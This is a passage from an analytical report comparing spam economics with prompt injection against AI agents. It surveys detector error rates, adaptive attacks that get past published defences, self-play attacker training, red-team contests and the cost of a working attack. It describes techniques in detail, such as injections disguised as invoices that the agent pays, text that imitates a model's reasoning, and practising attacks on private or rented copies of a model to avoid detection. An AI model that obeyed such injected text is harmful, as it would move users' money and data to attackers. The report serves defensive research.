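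Providers also use sender reputation, a record of how a computer or domain has behaved. Kanich and colleagues compared Storm's computers with a public blocklist of machines that had sent mail to decoy accounts. Of the 40,864 computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most were listed before the researchers saw them receive any orders, and the rest were typically added within about an hour and a half. Most domains accepted less mail from a computer after it was listed, but many small domains seemed to have no effective protection.

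Reputation is less useful if a spammer can forge the sender's address, which the original design of email allowed. Three checks now make that harder:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server checks against a public key that the domain publishes.
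- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that SPF or DKIM has verified the domain in the visible "From" line, and lets that domain's owner say what should happen to mail that fails.

A spammer can pass all three checks with a newly registered domain, but then has to build a reputation for that domain. According to the email company Leave Me Alone, Google expects bulk senders to use these checks and recommends that they keep spam complaints below 0.1%, or one recipient in a thousand.

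Google says in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail now blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and that the volume of spam is nearly 10 million emails a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If exactly 0.1% got through, roughly 10,000 would reach inboxes every minute. Outsiders can't check these figures, and it isn't clear how Google counts the spam it misses.

Attackers keep adapting. A Google security whitepaper reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from day to day. According to 9to5Google's *Gmail’s latest AI models helping block more scams this holiday season* (2024), Google has responded partly with a language model trained on spam, phishing and malware, which blocks 20% more spam than before. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* adds that users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes in the first month of the holiday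 season than a year earlier.

Recognition does need constant retraining, as the text CAPTCHA section concluded, but defenders can afford it more easily than that section suggested. Gmail can spread the cost of an update over all its users, while each spammer has to recover the cost of a new trick from one campaign, which the next update may cut short.

### Three banks

Spammers who get past the filters still have to collect their customers' money. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues considered this the weakest point in the business. They gathered nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010, grouped the shops they led to and placed more than 100 orders. Three banks handled the payments for over 95% of the spam-advertised medicines, replica goods and software in the study.

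Most of what a spammer needs is easy to replace. A web domain cost less than a dollar in bulk, and a hijacked computer in a Western country cost about 20 cents. But a new account for accepting card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly take such customers. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months and found that many of the sellers had changed banks, but only one bank was new to the study. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to a blacklist of the banks involved. Investigators could update the blacklist faster than sellers could find new banks, an advantage the researchers called "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community".

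Brand owners could use the card networks' existing rules. As Krebs on Security explains, Visa and MasterCard prohibit merchants from selling goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. A complaint goes to the merchant's bank, which must investigate and faces escalating fines if it neither contests the complaint nor stops the sales. A test purchase costing a few tens of dollars is usually enough to identify the bank.

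Microsoft began filing complaints in November 2011. Slides by Savage (2013) reproduce messages from sellers of counterfeit software to the spammers who advertised for them. One seller said its bank had suddenly frozen its accounts, and another closed while it looked for a new bank. Two months later, a leading spammer wrote that the trade was nearing its end.

Pharmacies proved harder to stop. Researchers followed 48 pharmacy and software merchant accounts that had drawn complaints. After the account went out of use, the seller moved to another bank in 69% of cases. Only 21% of sellers made no further successful sale, compared with 18% for accounts without complaints. But moving was expensive, because a bank could keep a deposit that sometimes exceeded $1 million. Some pharmacies tried to keep out investigators by demanding photo ID from new customers. One spammer complained that only about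 10% of his orders were now going through.

Payment pressure lowers v, the value of a success, and adds to the seller's fixed costs. It doesn't require anyone to recognise spam, so spammers can't escape it by writing more cleverly.

### What containment costs

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. It estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, or about $100 for every dollar of revenue. The true ratio should be higher because the cost excludes other countries. The revenue estimate draws on infiltration studies like the one of Storm, so it doesn't independently confirm how little spam earned.

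Rao and Reiley add that spam would have cost much more without private spending on anti-spam technology. That spending was worthwhile, though expensive. A spammer who ignores the harm to others will keep going for a very small profit, so everyone else has to keep paying for filters.

Bulk spam is probably closer to a stable equilibrium than any of the bot cases. Gmail kept nearly all of the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign out of test inboxes in 2008, and Google reports a similarly high blocking rate now. The two figures measure different things, and there is no comparable record of spending over time, but nothing suggests that spammers are close to overwhelming the large providers.

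### Fraud aimed at one company

The same defences have done much less to stop business email compromise, in which a criminal impersonates an executive, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. The FBI puts reported losses at $3 billion in 2025, second only to investment fraud. Victims sent most of the money by wire transfer, according to CyberScoop. The website TrendFlows, relaying a law firm's summary, reports 24,768 complaints, or an average loss of about $123,000, compared with just under $100 for the average order from Storm's pharmacy.

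The criminals don't keep all of that $123,000, but v is still large enough to pay for hours of research on each victim. The fraudster may send only a handful of emails, so the provider has no campaign to notice. An email from a supplier's hijacked account passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC and benefits from the supplier's good reputation. It may contain only a request to use new bank details for the next invoice, with no link or attachment. Investigators also can't make a test purchase, because there is no shop.

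The labour of researching each target has limited email fraud against companies more than filters have. In a hypothetical case, a fraudster who spends $500 of effort on each company and keeps $50,000 from each success breaks even by succeeding once in 100 attempts. If a language model can do the same research for $5, the fraudster breaks even by succeeding once in 10,000.

The official figures show little sign of this so far. The security company SOCRadar reports that the FBI linked just over $30 million of the 2025 losses to AI, or about 1%. That is probably an underestimate, because victims rarely know how a fraudster wrote an email. AI could make targeted fraud easier to detect in one respect. Someone who sends a million individually researched emails is sending in bulk again, and a provider can look for the domains, accounts and computers the emails share.

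### Bulk and targeted injections

Some prompt injections resemble bulk spam: an attacker plants nearly the same text in thousands of emails or web pages. A company that runs a popular agent can see what many users' agents are reading, just as Google can see many copies of a spam campaign in Gmail, and can block the text for everyone after the first few attacks succeed. Other injections are more like business email compromise. The attacker studies one company's agent, writes a message that fits its work, and may need to send it only once.

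Bulk injections could still be more profitable than bulk spam. Nearly everyone who received Storm's emails ignored them, while an agent reads whatever its user asks it to process. Storm's other emails also got recipients to run a malicious program roughly 50 to 70 times as often as its pharmacy emails produced a sale. An injection that steals files doesn't need a customer or a merchant account, although the thief still has to turn the files into money.

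Even so, the history of email spam suggests that large providers will contain bulk injections, while targeted injections will remain profitable and cause most of the losses. This prediction would be wrong if bulk injections still caused most of the financial losses after several years of central filtering.

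## Filters that try to recognise injected instructions

Many developers protect agents with a detector that works much like a spam filter. They train it on examples of injections and run it on each document before the agent reads it. Of all the defences against injection, this one most resembles bot detection.

### From training pages to an alarm

A detector is usually a small language model that gives each document a score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, describe one developed at Perplexity. They assembled 38,675 web pages containing injections, most of them from real websites, and paired each page with a copy that lacked only the injection. They trained the detector to score attacked pages high and clean pages low, and to score each attacked page above its clean copy by a set margin.

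The pairs help stop the detector from relying on features unrelated to the attack. If the attacked pages mostly came from forums and the clean ones from newspapers, it might learn to recognise forums instead of injected instructions. *InjecGuard* (2024) found that some popular detectors had learned to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack, even in harmless sentences.

In use, a filter works like this:

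1. The agent's software fetches a page, email or file.
2. The detector scores it, and the software compares the score with a threshold.
3. If the score is below the threshold, the document goes to the agent unchanged.
4. If the score is above it, the software withholds the document, deletes the suspicious sentences or stops the agent.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, point out that withheld text never reaches the model, so the model can't correct the filter's mistake.

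Perplexity's detector caught about 98% of attacked pages in their original web format and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean ones. False alarms rose to 7.4% when the software converted the pages to simpler formatted text beforehand. The detector costs about 18 cents per thousand pages to run, compared with $19 to $181 for leading general models. In most cases, the general models also wrongly flagged more clean pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, flagged 14–15% of them.

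### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose an agent service handles a million documents a month, and attackers have poisoned 100 of them. A filter that catches 95% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones will catch 95 poisoned documents and flag 9,999 clean ones, or about 105 false alarms per catch. A person who spent a minute checking each false alarm would need about 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. To get down to one false alarm per catch, the filter could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 10,500.

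Spam is easier to filter because it is so common. If half of all emails are spam, a filter with the same error rates catches 95 spam emails for every false alarm. People can also check their junk folder for a missing message, but if a filter makes an agent skip an invoice, the user may never find out.

The true share of poisoned documents is unknown, but Perplexity's data suggest that most alarms are false. Over about a year, Chen and colleagues collected 1.09 million distinct pages that a working browser agent had read and that either a classifier or a keyword search had marked as suspicious. Three AI models then voted on whether each page contained a real injection. They found one in only 5.3% of the pages, or about 18 harmless pages for every real injection. This is only a rough guide, because the keyword matches may have lowered the share and Perplexity may have deliberately made its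 classifier oversensitive.

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a widely used detector from Meta. At its default setting, PromptGuard caught 23% of injections and wrongly flagged 2.9% of clean text. A higher threshold cut the false alarms to 1%, but the detector then caught only 13% of injections.

False alarms are also much more common on some subjects. Shire and Kim trained a detector that was nearly perfect on ordinary test data, but it blocked 31% of harmless prompts on topics such as security and system instructions. Most of the prompts it wrongly blocked received very high scores, so a different threshold wouldn't have fixed the problem. The researchers chose these prompts to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary traffic should be lower. But a company's security team might routinely send its agent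 documents like these.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

All these error rates come from attacks that nobody had tailored to the detector. The 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked with tailored text were of four kinds:

- **Prompting:** Spotlighting marks which text to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds protective wording chosen by an optimisation program.
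- **Training:** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach the model itself to resist.
- **Filtering:** Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor use separate detectors.
- **Secret checks:** Data Sentinel tests whether a document distracts a model from repeating a secret key. MELON runs the agent again with a different request and looks for actions that occur both times.

RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

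The researchers used four kinds of attack, each of which repeatedly proposes a text, observes the result and improves it. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose better words. Reinforcement learning attacks train a model on the results of its own attempts. In search attacks, a language model writes variations on the best earlier attempts. For the human attack, the researchers held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

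Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had held the success rate of fixed attacks to as little as 1%, but the search attack succeeded in more than 95% of scenarios. Against MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and against Circuit Breakers and StruQ every time. Secrecy gave MELON limited protection, since the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios without any information about MELON and in 95% once the attacker knew how it worked.

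The results for the four filters, protecting an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, also show what each filter cost the user and the attacker. An adaptive attack counts as successful here if any of up to 800 tries worked:

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Median tries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
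| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard resisted the attack best, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. The median numbers of tries exclude scenarios in which the attack never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the difficulty. The search attack also had access to the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker usually doesn't have.

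Together, the human contestants beat every challenge. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and the best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The contestants' collective score of 100% exaggerates their advantage, because many people could try each scenario while the search ran only once.

### AutoDojo's small budget

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker with far fewer resources, who doesn't know which defence is in place and sees only how often each version of an injection works. The attacker uses a language model to examine the earlier attempts, guess why they failed and write a new one, with a limit of six rounds.

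They tested ten defences on five models. PIGuard blocked every fixed attack, but adapted attacks got past it on every model:

| Model | Adapted attack, no filter | Adapted attack, PIGuard | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 28.0% | 67% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 4.6% | 63% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 10.5% | 89% | 46% |
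| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 5.1% | 77% | 47% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.8% | 70% | 47% |

The attack figures are shares of 389 test cases. The 28% on GPT-4o-mini is the most striking result, but that model is old and unusually vulnerable. PIGuard still prevented most of the adapted attacks on Gemini. Claude Haiku 4.5 already resisted nearly all attacks on its own. Adding the filter prevented about one more attack per hundred cases, but the agent completed 23 fewer of every hundred user tasks.

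More rounds helped the attacker only a little. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 26% of the time with two rounds and 31% with 12. Showing the attacking model PIGuard's scores reduced success from 28% to 23%, because the model then wrote text that passed the filter but was less likely to persuade the agent.

In one test, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack addressed the AI directly, and PIGuard deleted almost all of it. The adapted version looked like an ordinary invoice with the attacker's account as the payee, and the agent paid it. Criminals who send companies fake invoices use the same trick on people.

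The wording of the user's request also mattered. With PIGuard protecting GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded in 17% of cases when the user specified the whole task, 31% when some details came from a document, and 54% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. There were only 24 cases of the last kind. A filter can't easily remove suspicious instructions from a to-do list when the user wants the agent to follow the list.

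### Why fixed lists mislead

Testing against a fixed list of attacks measures how well a defence handles attacks somebody has already written. The developer may have trained the detector on similar examples, and can keep adjusting it until every attack on the list fails, but an attacker only needs to find a wording that isn't on the list.

*MUZZLE* (2026) tested several detectors on injections from a new attack generator. The reported results from the detectors' own tests were all near-perfect, but Data Sentinel caught only 1.3% of the new injections. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li found that attackers' first messages, sent before they could respond to a failure, succeeded 0–1% of the time.

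A company that tests its agents only against the exact wording of real attacks might wrongly conclude that it hardly needs a defence. When Chen and colleagues replayed injections from real websites word for word, the injections succeeded in only 0.5–4% of tasks, depending on the model. With up to 64 attempts to revise them, the success rate rose to 31% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5 and 79–95% against five other models.

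### Can retraining keep up?

Developers can add each new attack to the training data, as they do for spam filters. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tried this with pop-ups that look harmless but have buttons leading to an attacker's page or download. Adaptive versions of these pop-ups had succeeded in about 92% of test runs across a range of defences, with at most ten tries per page.

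Retraining one detector on the attack pages stopped all the attacks in their original form. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for agents that see only screenshots, and to 77% for agents that also use the page's code. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Training on Perplexity's pairs of attacked and clean pages might prevent some of these false alarms by showing a detector what harmless pop-ups look like.

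Ma and colleagues point out that even after a detector has been retrained well, the attacker can run the same search against the new version. As with email, a single update protects every user, but defenders must also test each update on harmless documents for false alarms, which the attacker can ignore.

### What filters are still good for

Defenders can reply that most attackers don't behave like these research teams. The low success of unmodified injections suggests that many attackers haven't adapted them to current agents. A lightweight filter can remove many of these injections, and Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors for this limited purpose.

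In the opening section's invented email campaign, the attacker needed to send about 51,000 emails to break even. If a filter catches 95% of them, an attacker who doesn't adapt needs to send about 1.7 million, which would be hard to hide. If the attacker finds a version that the filter catches only half the time, the break-even point falls to about 104,000. The filter therefore mainly hinders attackers who don't adapt to it.

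Filters also raise F, the cost of finding a working attack, but apparently not by much. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard increased the median number of tries from 13 to 46. At a hypothetical ten cents a try, F rises from $1.30 to $4.60. On a live service, 46 attempts might alert the provider, which could then close the account. The attacker can reduce that risk by practising elsewhere. When Zhang and colleagues took pages that had worked on one agent and tried them on two others with the same defences, the average success rate was still 84–95%.

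Detection may also work better when it is kept separate from the agent's main job. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection in the BrowseSafe++ tests, the same model flagged that injection when asked only to look for attacks. A separate check could have stopped many of these attacks, though it would also have raised false alarms.

Filters may be most useful for revealing attacks repeated across many sites. A single alarm is weak evidence when there are 100 false alarms for every attack caught, but evidence from the same odd passage on 500 unrelated websites is much stronger. A large provider can spot such repetition, as it does with bulk spam, and use the passage to train the next detector. An alarm can also trigger a milder response than blocking, such as temporarily limiting what the agent may do.

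### Comparing the results with bots and spam

If filters follow the pattern of text CAPTCHAs, they will keep failing against rewritten attacks, and rewriting an attack will take less work than updating the filter. Filters have failed as predicted. PIGuard, the most resistant of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested, first appeared in 2024, and by October 2025 they could get past it in 71% of scenarios. Six automated rounds of rewriting also seem to take less work than collecting new examples and retraining a detector, though nobody has compared the total effort.

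Image CAPTCHAs suggested that a defence which stops automated attacks but not skilled people would last only a year or two. It's too early to tell whether this holds for filters, because people still outperformed the search attack in 2025, and AutoDojo's automated attacks in 2026 used different tasks and a much smaller budget.

If injections follow the pattern of spam, large providers will contain the bulk ones while targeted ones stay profitable. The filter results are consistent with this prediction. Perplexity could gather tens of thousands of real injections from pages its agent had read, while PIGuard did not flag a forged invoice written for one task. But central filtering will probably be harder for agents than for email, because injections are rarer than spam and a false alarm can stop an agent from doing its job.

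## Training models to ignore injected instructions

When a filter withholds a suspicious document, the agent loses any useful information in it. A model that ignored the planted instruction could still use the rest of the document, so developers also try to train models to ignore such instructions.

### Ranking instructions by their source

OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which Eric Wallace and others at the company proposed in 2024. Instructions from the company that runs the model rank highest, followed by the app developer's instructions, then the user's, and finally any text that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email.

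*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) states the rule as a procedure. The procedure starts with every response the model could give and keeps those that obey the highest-ranking instructions. From these, it keeps the ones that also obey the next rank, and so on down. It ignores any instruction that would rule out every remaining response. So if the company says never to reveal a PIN, and the user asks for the PIN and for replies in French, the model should refuse in French.

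This rule alone doesn't stop injections. A user's request to "summarise my email" doesn't conflict with an injected instruction to "forward the tax documents", because an agent can do both. Developers also have to teach the model that text from a tool can supply facts for the user's task but can't add a new task.

Guo and colleagues gave each training task a high-ranking instruction that a short program could check, such as "output must be valid JSON", and left a blank for a lower-ranking message. An attacking model without safety guardrails filled the blank with a message meant to make the defending model disobey the high-ranking instruction. It tested the message and used the result to revise it, repeating this until it ran out of tries. The defending model then answered the final version several times, and reinforcement learning made answers that obeyed the high-ranking instruction more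 likely.

A model could do well on many such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password. To discourage this, the researchers added harmless requests that look forbidden and counted a refusal as a failure. After training, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-Mini resisted 88.2% of attacks from human testers who adapted their attempts to it, up from 63.8%. Its score on the harmless requests rose from 79% to 100%. Its answers to ordinary questions got slightly worse, beating those of an older OpenAI model 66% of the time, down from 71%.

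### Training attacker and defender together

The attacking model in that experiment could revise a message, but it never learned from one task to the next. In self-play, both models learn. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI used self-play to train an attacker called GPT-Red:

1. The training software picks an ordinary task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a secret key to an outside address.
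2. The defender starts the task. The software pauses it at a point where an outsider could plausibly have written something, such as the body of an email.
3. The attacker drafts an injection, tests it on the defender, studies the response and revises the draft.
4. The software rejects the final draft if it breaks the rules, for example by changing something that an outsider couldn't reach.
5. Otherwise the software inserts the draft, and the defender carries on with the task.
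6. The attacker earns a reward if it reached its goal. The defender earns one if it resisted and finished the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both.

The defender has to finish the task to earn its reward, because otherwise it could become safe by giving up whenever a page looked odd.

In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, so the team trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different weaknesses. This training took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, so few other organisations could repeat it.

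Self-play gives defenders part of the advantage that CAPTCHA designers once had, because a developer with a good enough attacking model can generate much of the hostile text before real attackers do.

A much smaller academic project suggests that the method doesn't depend on OpenAI's resources. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model against both current and past versions of an attacker, so that it would keep resisting older attacks. This reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks from 41% to 26%. They then trained the model to imitate stronger models that had finished their tasks safely while under attack, and the rate fell to 0.2%. The share of attacked tasks that it completed safely rose from 40% to 76%. The test attacker could revise its injections during a task but didn't learn from one task to the next, so an attacker trained against the finished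 model might succeed more often.

### Variety in the training attacks

Thousands of successful attacks collected by a developer may all be versions of the same attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. Two published attack generators, RL-Hammer and PISmith, attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B on each collection, using both reinforcement learning and imitation of correct behaviour, and tested them with three unfamiliar attacks.

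The table gives the success rate of the best of the three unfamiliar attacks, as a share of 40 test tasks:

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
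| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Training on PISmith's larger collection of attacks produced a weaker defence than training on RL-Hammer's in three of four comparisons, but only one of the gaps is large. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, puts that gap at 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and adds that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The other gaps are one or two tasks each. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that extra attacks may not help, but weak evidence that they weaken the defence.

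PIPETTE, the researchers' own generator, provides better evidence that variety helps. It sorts successful attacks by the trick they use and gives the attacking model an extra reward for a trick that isn't yet in the collection. RL-Hammer and PISmith also encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, so an attacking model can score well by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PIPETTE produced the largest collection of the three and the strongest defence in every comparison. The collection's size could explain some of the improvement, though size alone clearly didn't help PISmith.

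Training can also make a model less useful. Imitation training on the two older collections cut the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to about 16%. One likely reason is that the model learned to stop whenever a document contained anything phrased as a command. Reinforcement learning did less damage, but a single reward at the end of a task doesn't identify which step went wrong.

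PIPETTE's training method addresses this by scoring each word the model produces. The score compares how likely the word would be if the model were told to ignore the injection with how likely it would be if the model were told to obey it. With this method, both small models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before any training.

### The Gray Swan competition

Defences that work in a laboratory may fail against people with an incentive to break them. In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public contest with $40,000 in prizes and support from several AI developers and from government institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios an attack counted as a success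 only if the agent did something harmful and gave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind (2025) had already described using automated attacks to harden Gemini, so a developer's use of such attacks in training is weak evidence of how well the training worked.

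A low success rate per attempt can hide many weaknesses. Contestants broke Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

The contest gave attackers some advantages. They could read the agent's conversation up to the point of the injection, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Most of the models also ran without their extended reasoning mode, which may have made them easier to manipulate.

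The researchers then replayed a sample of the successful attacks on the other models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44–81% of the time on other models. But attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5, so an attacker who practises on a weak model mostly learns to beat weak models.

### GPT-Red against people and against GPT-5.6

OpenAI recreated the competition's scenarios and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the original targets. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. Some of this gap probably comes from testing drafts of attacks. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched people when it wrote a single untested attack, and did much better once it could test its drafts. Wallace and colleagues caution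 that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

Even so, the result fits the prediction from image CAPTCHAs that automated attackers would soon catch up with skilled people. People were still ahead in the October 2025 tests of twelve defences, but by July 2026 an automated attacker was well ahead of people, though on different tasks.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. An early version of GPT-Red had found that text imitating a model's own reasoning fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. Such attacks succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol also fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections.

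That last figure applies only to hostile text in the chat itself. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that failure rates were higher when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. In the recreated competition, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was just under 4%. On sets of attacks and tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

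The training worked against the attacks it targeted. But GPT-5.6 was trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so its success against GPT-Red may overstate how well it would do against an unfamiliar attacker of similar skill.

### Sixteen cooperating attackers

Google DeepMind tested its models against a different kind of automated attacker, described in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026). Each attack used eight teams of two AI agents. The agents shared notes and a list of their best attempts so far. Each agent could test 20 drafts on the defender, 320 in total, and the search ended as soon as one worked.

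In one of the 100 scenarios, the user asked for help booking a tutoring session, and the attackers tried to make the agent record a set of blood pressure readings. The attackers' goals were usually harmless because the researchers were testing whether a model would follow a stranger's instructions at all, not whether it could recognise a crime. A model might resist more strongly if the injection asked for a bank password. On the other hand, the attackers had to get nearly every detail of the action right, which made their job harder.

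The researchers also switched off the protections that Google places around its models. The table shows how often each defender resisted, as a percentage of scenarios:

| Defender | Gemini 3.6 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 3.7 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 tries | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
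| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 9 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Differences of a few points mean little. In a separate experiment, Gemini 3.6 Flash resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash in 17% of scenarios, not 11%.

Argon, the strongest model tested, resisted every attack by the three weaker Gemini models. But when copies of Argon attacked it, its resistance fell to 87% at 150 tries and 66% at 320. Argon was better than the other attackers at making the unrelated action look like a necessary part of the user's task. The three open-weight defenders, which anyone can download, nearly always failed, even against the weakest attacker.

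In one smaller test with Google's outside protections switched on, GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash in 80 scenarios from an older benchmark and succeeded in six within 25 tries. The scenarios and budgets differ too much between tests to show how far the protections helped, but the protections didn't completely stop attacks by a freely available model.

### What a working attack costs

Training mainly raises F, the cost of finding an attack. At 150 tries per scenario, 100 searches against Argon use at most 15,000 tries and produce 13 working attacks, or one for every 1,150 tries. The true number is lower because successful searches stop early. The same calculation works for other pairings:

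| Attacker | Defender | Success within 150 tries | Tries per working attack, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Kimi K3 | 95% | 160 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 230 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 1,150 |
| Kimi K3 | Gemini 4 Argon | about 3% | 4,500 |

Longer searches made Argon somewhat easier to beat. With up to 320 tries per scenario, the attackers needed at most about 880 tries per working attack.

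If each attempt costs 50 cents, including the attacking agents' reasoning, a working attack costs about $115 on Gemini 3.8 Flash and $575 on Argon. The 50-cent figure is a guess, but even ten times as much wouldn't deter someone who hopes to steal $100,000 from a company. The cost might deter an attacker who expects to make only a few hundred dollars before someone blocks the attack.

These estimates could be off in either direction. Many successful attacks failed when Dziemian and colleagues replayed them on the same models, so an attack that works once may not work reliably. But attackers can also reuse what they learn. The searches in the table started with a fixed list of strategies. When the agents could carry new strategies from one scenario to the next, Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance to Argon fell from 34% to 5%, which lowers the estimate to about 160 tries. The study doesn't report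 the same experiment with Argon as the defender.

### When someone notices the failed tries

On a live service, an attacker pays for computing and may also have to replace closed accounts. If the provider notices one failed try in 100 and closes the account, an attacker who needs 1,150 tries would lose about 12 accounts on average, and one who needs 230 would lose about two. If a new account requires only a $3 phone number, replacing 12 accounts would add only $36.

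The calculation changes if the attacker can't replace the account. An attacker might, for example, have taken over a supplier's mailbox to send injections to one customer's agent. If the customer notices one try in 100, the attacker has about a 10% chance of making 230 tries unnoticed, but only about a one in 100,000 chance of making 1,150. Making the model five times harder to beat therefore helps far more when each failed try risks an account that is hard to replace.

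When a provider closes an attacker's account, it also keeps the attacker's failed drafts of injected instructions, which it can use to train the next model. But it has to recognise the drafts first. The high false alarm rates of filters suggest that isolated attempts will be hard to spot, though a series of hundreds of similar drafts should be easier.

### Practising in private

An attacker with a private copy of the target can avoid all these risks. Anyone can download an open-weight model, attack it on their own machines and send only the finished injection to the victim. They can also read the model's reasoning, which developers of closed models usually hide. When the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash attack another copy of itself, letting it see the defender's reasoning lowered the defender's resistance from 73% to 61%. A company that builds an agent on an open-weight model therefore has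 a weaker defender and lets attackers practise on their own copy of it.

An attacker targeting an agent built on a closed model can practice by renting the same model and imitating the rest of the system. OpenAI demonstrated this on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in the company's office as a small business. GPT-Red developed its attacks in a simulation and then used them on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, had the agent order a product worth more than $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order. The machine's operator would have had little chance to notice the practice runs. When an attacker practices on a rented model, only the company that supplies the model could see them.

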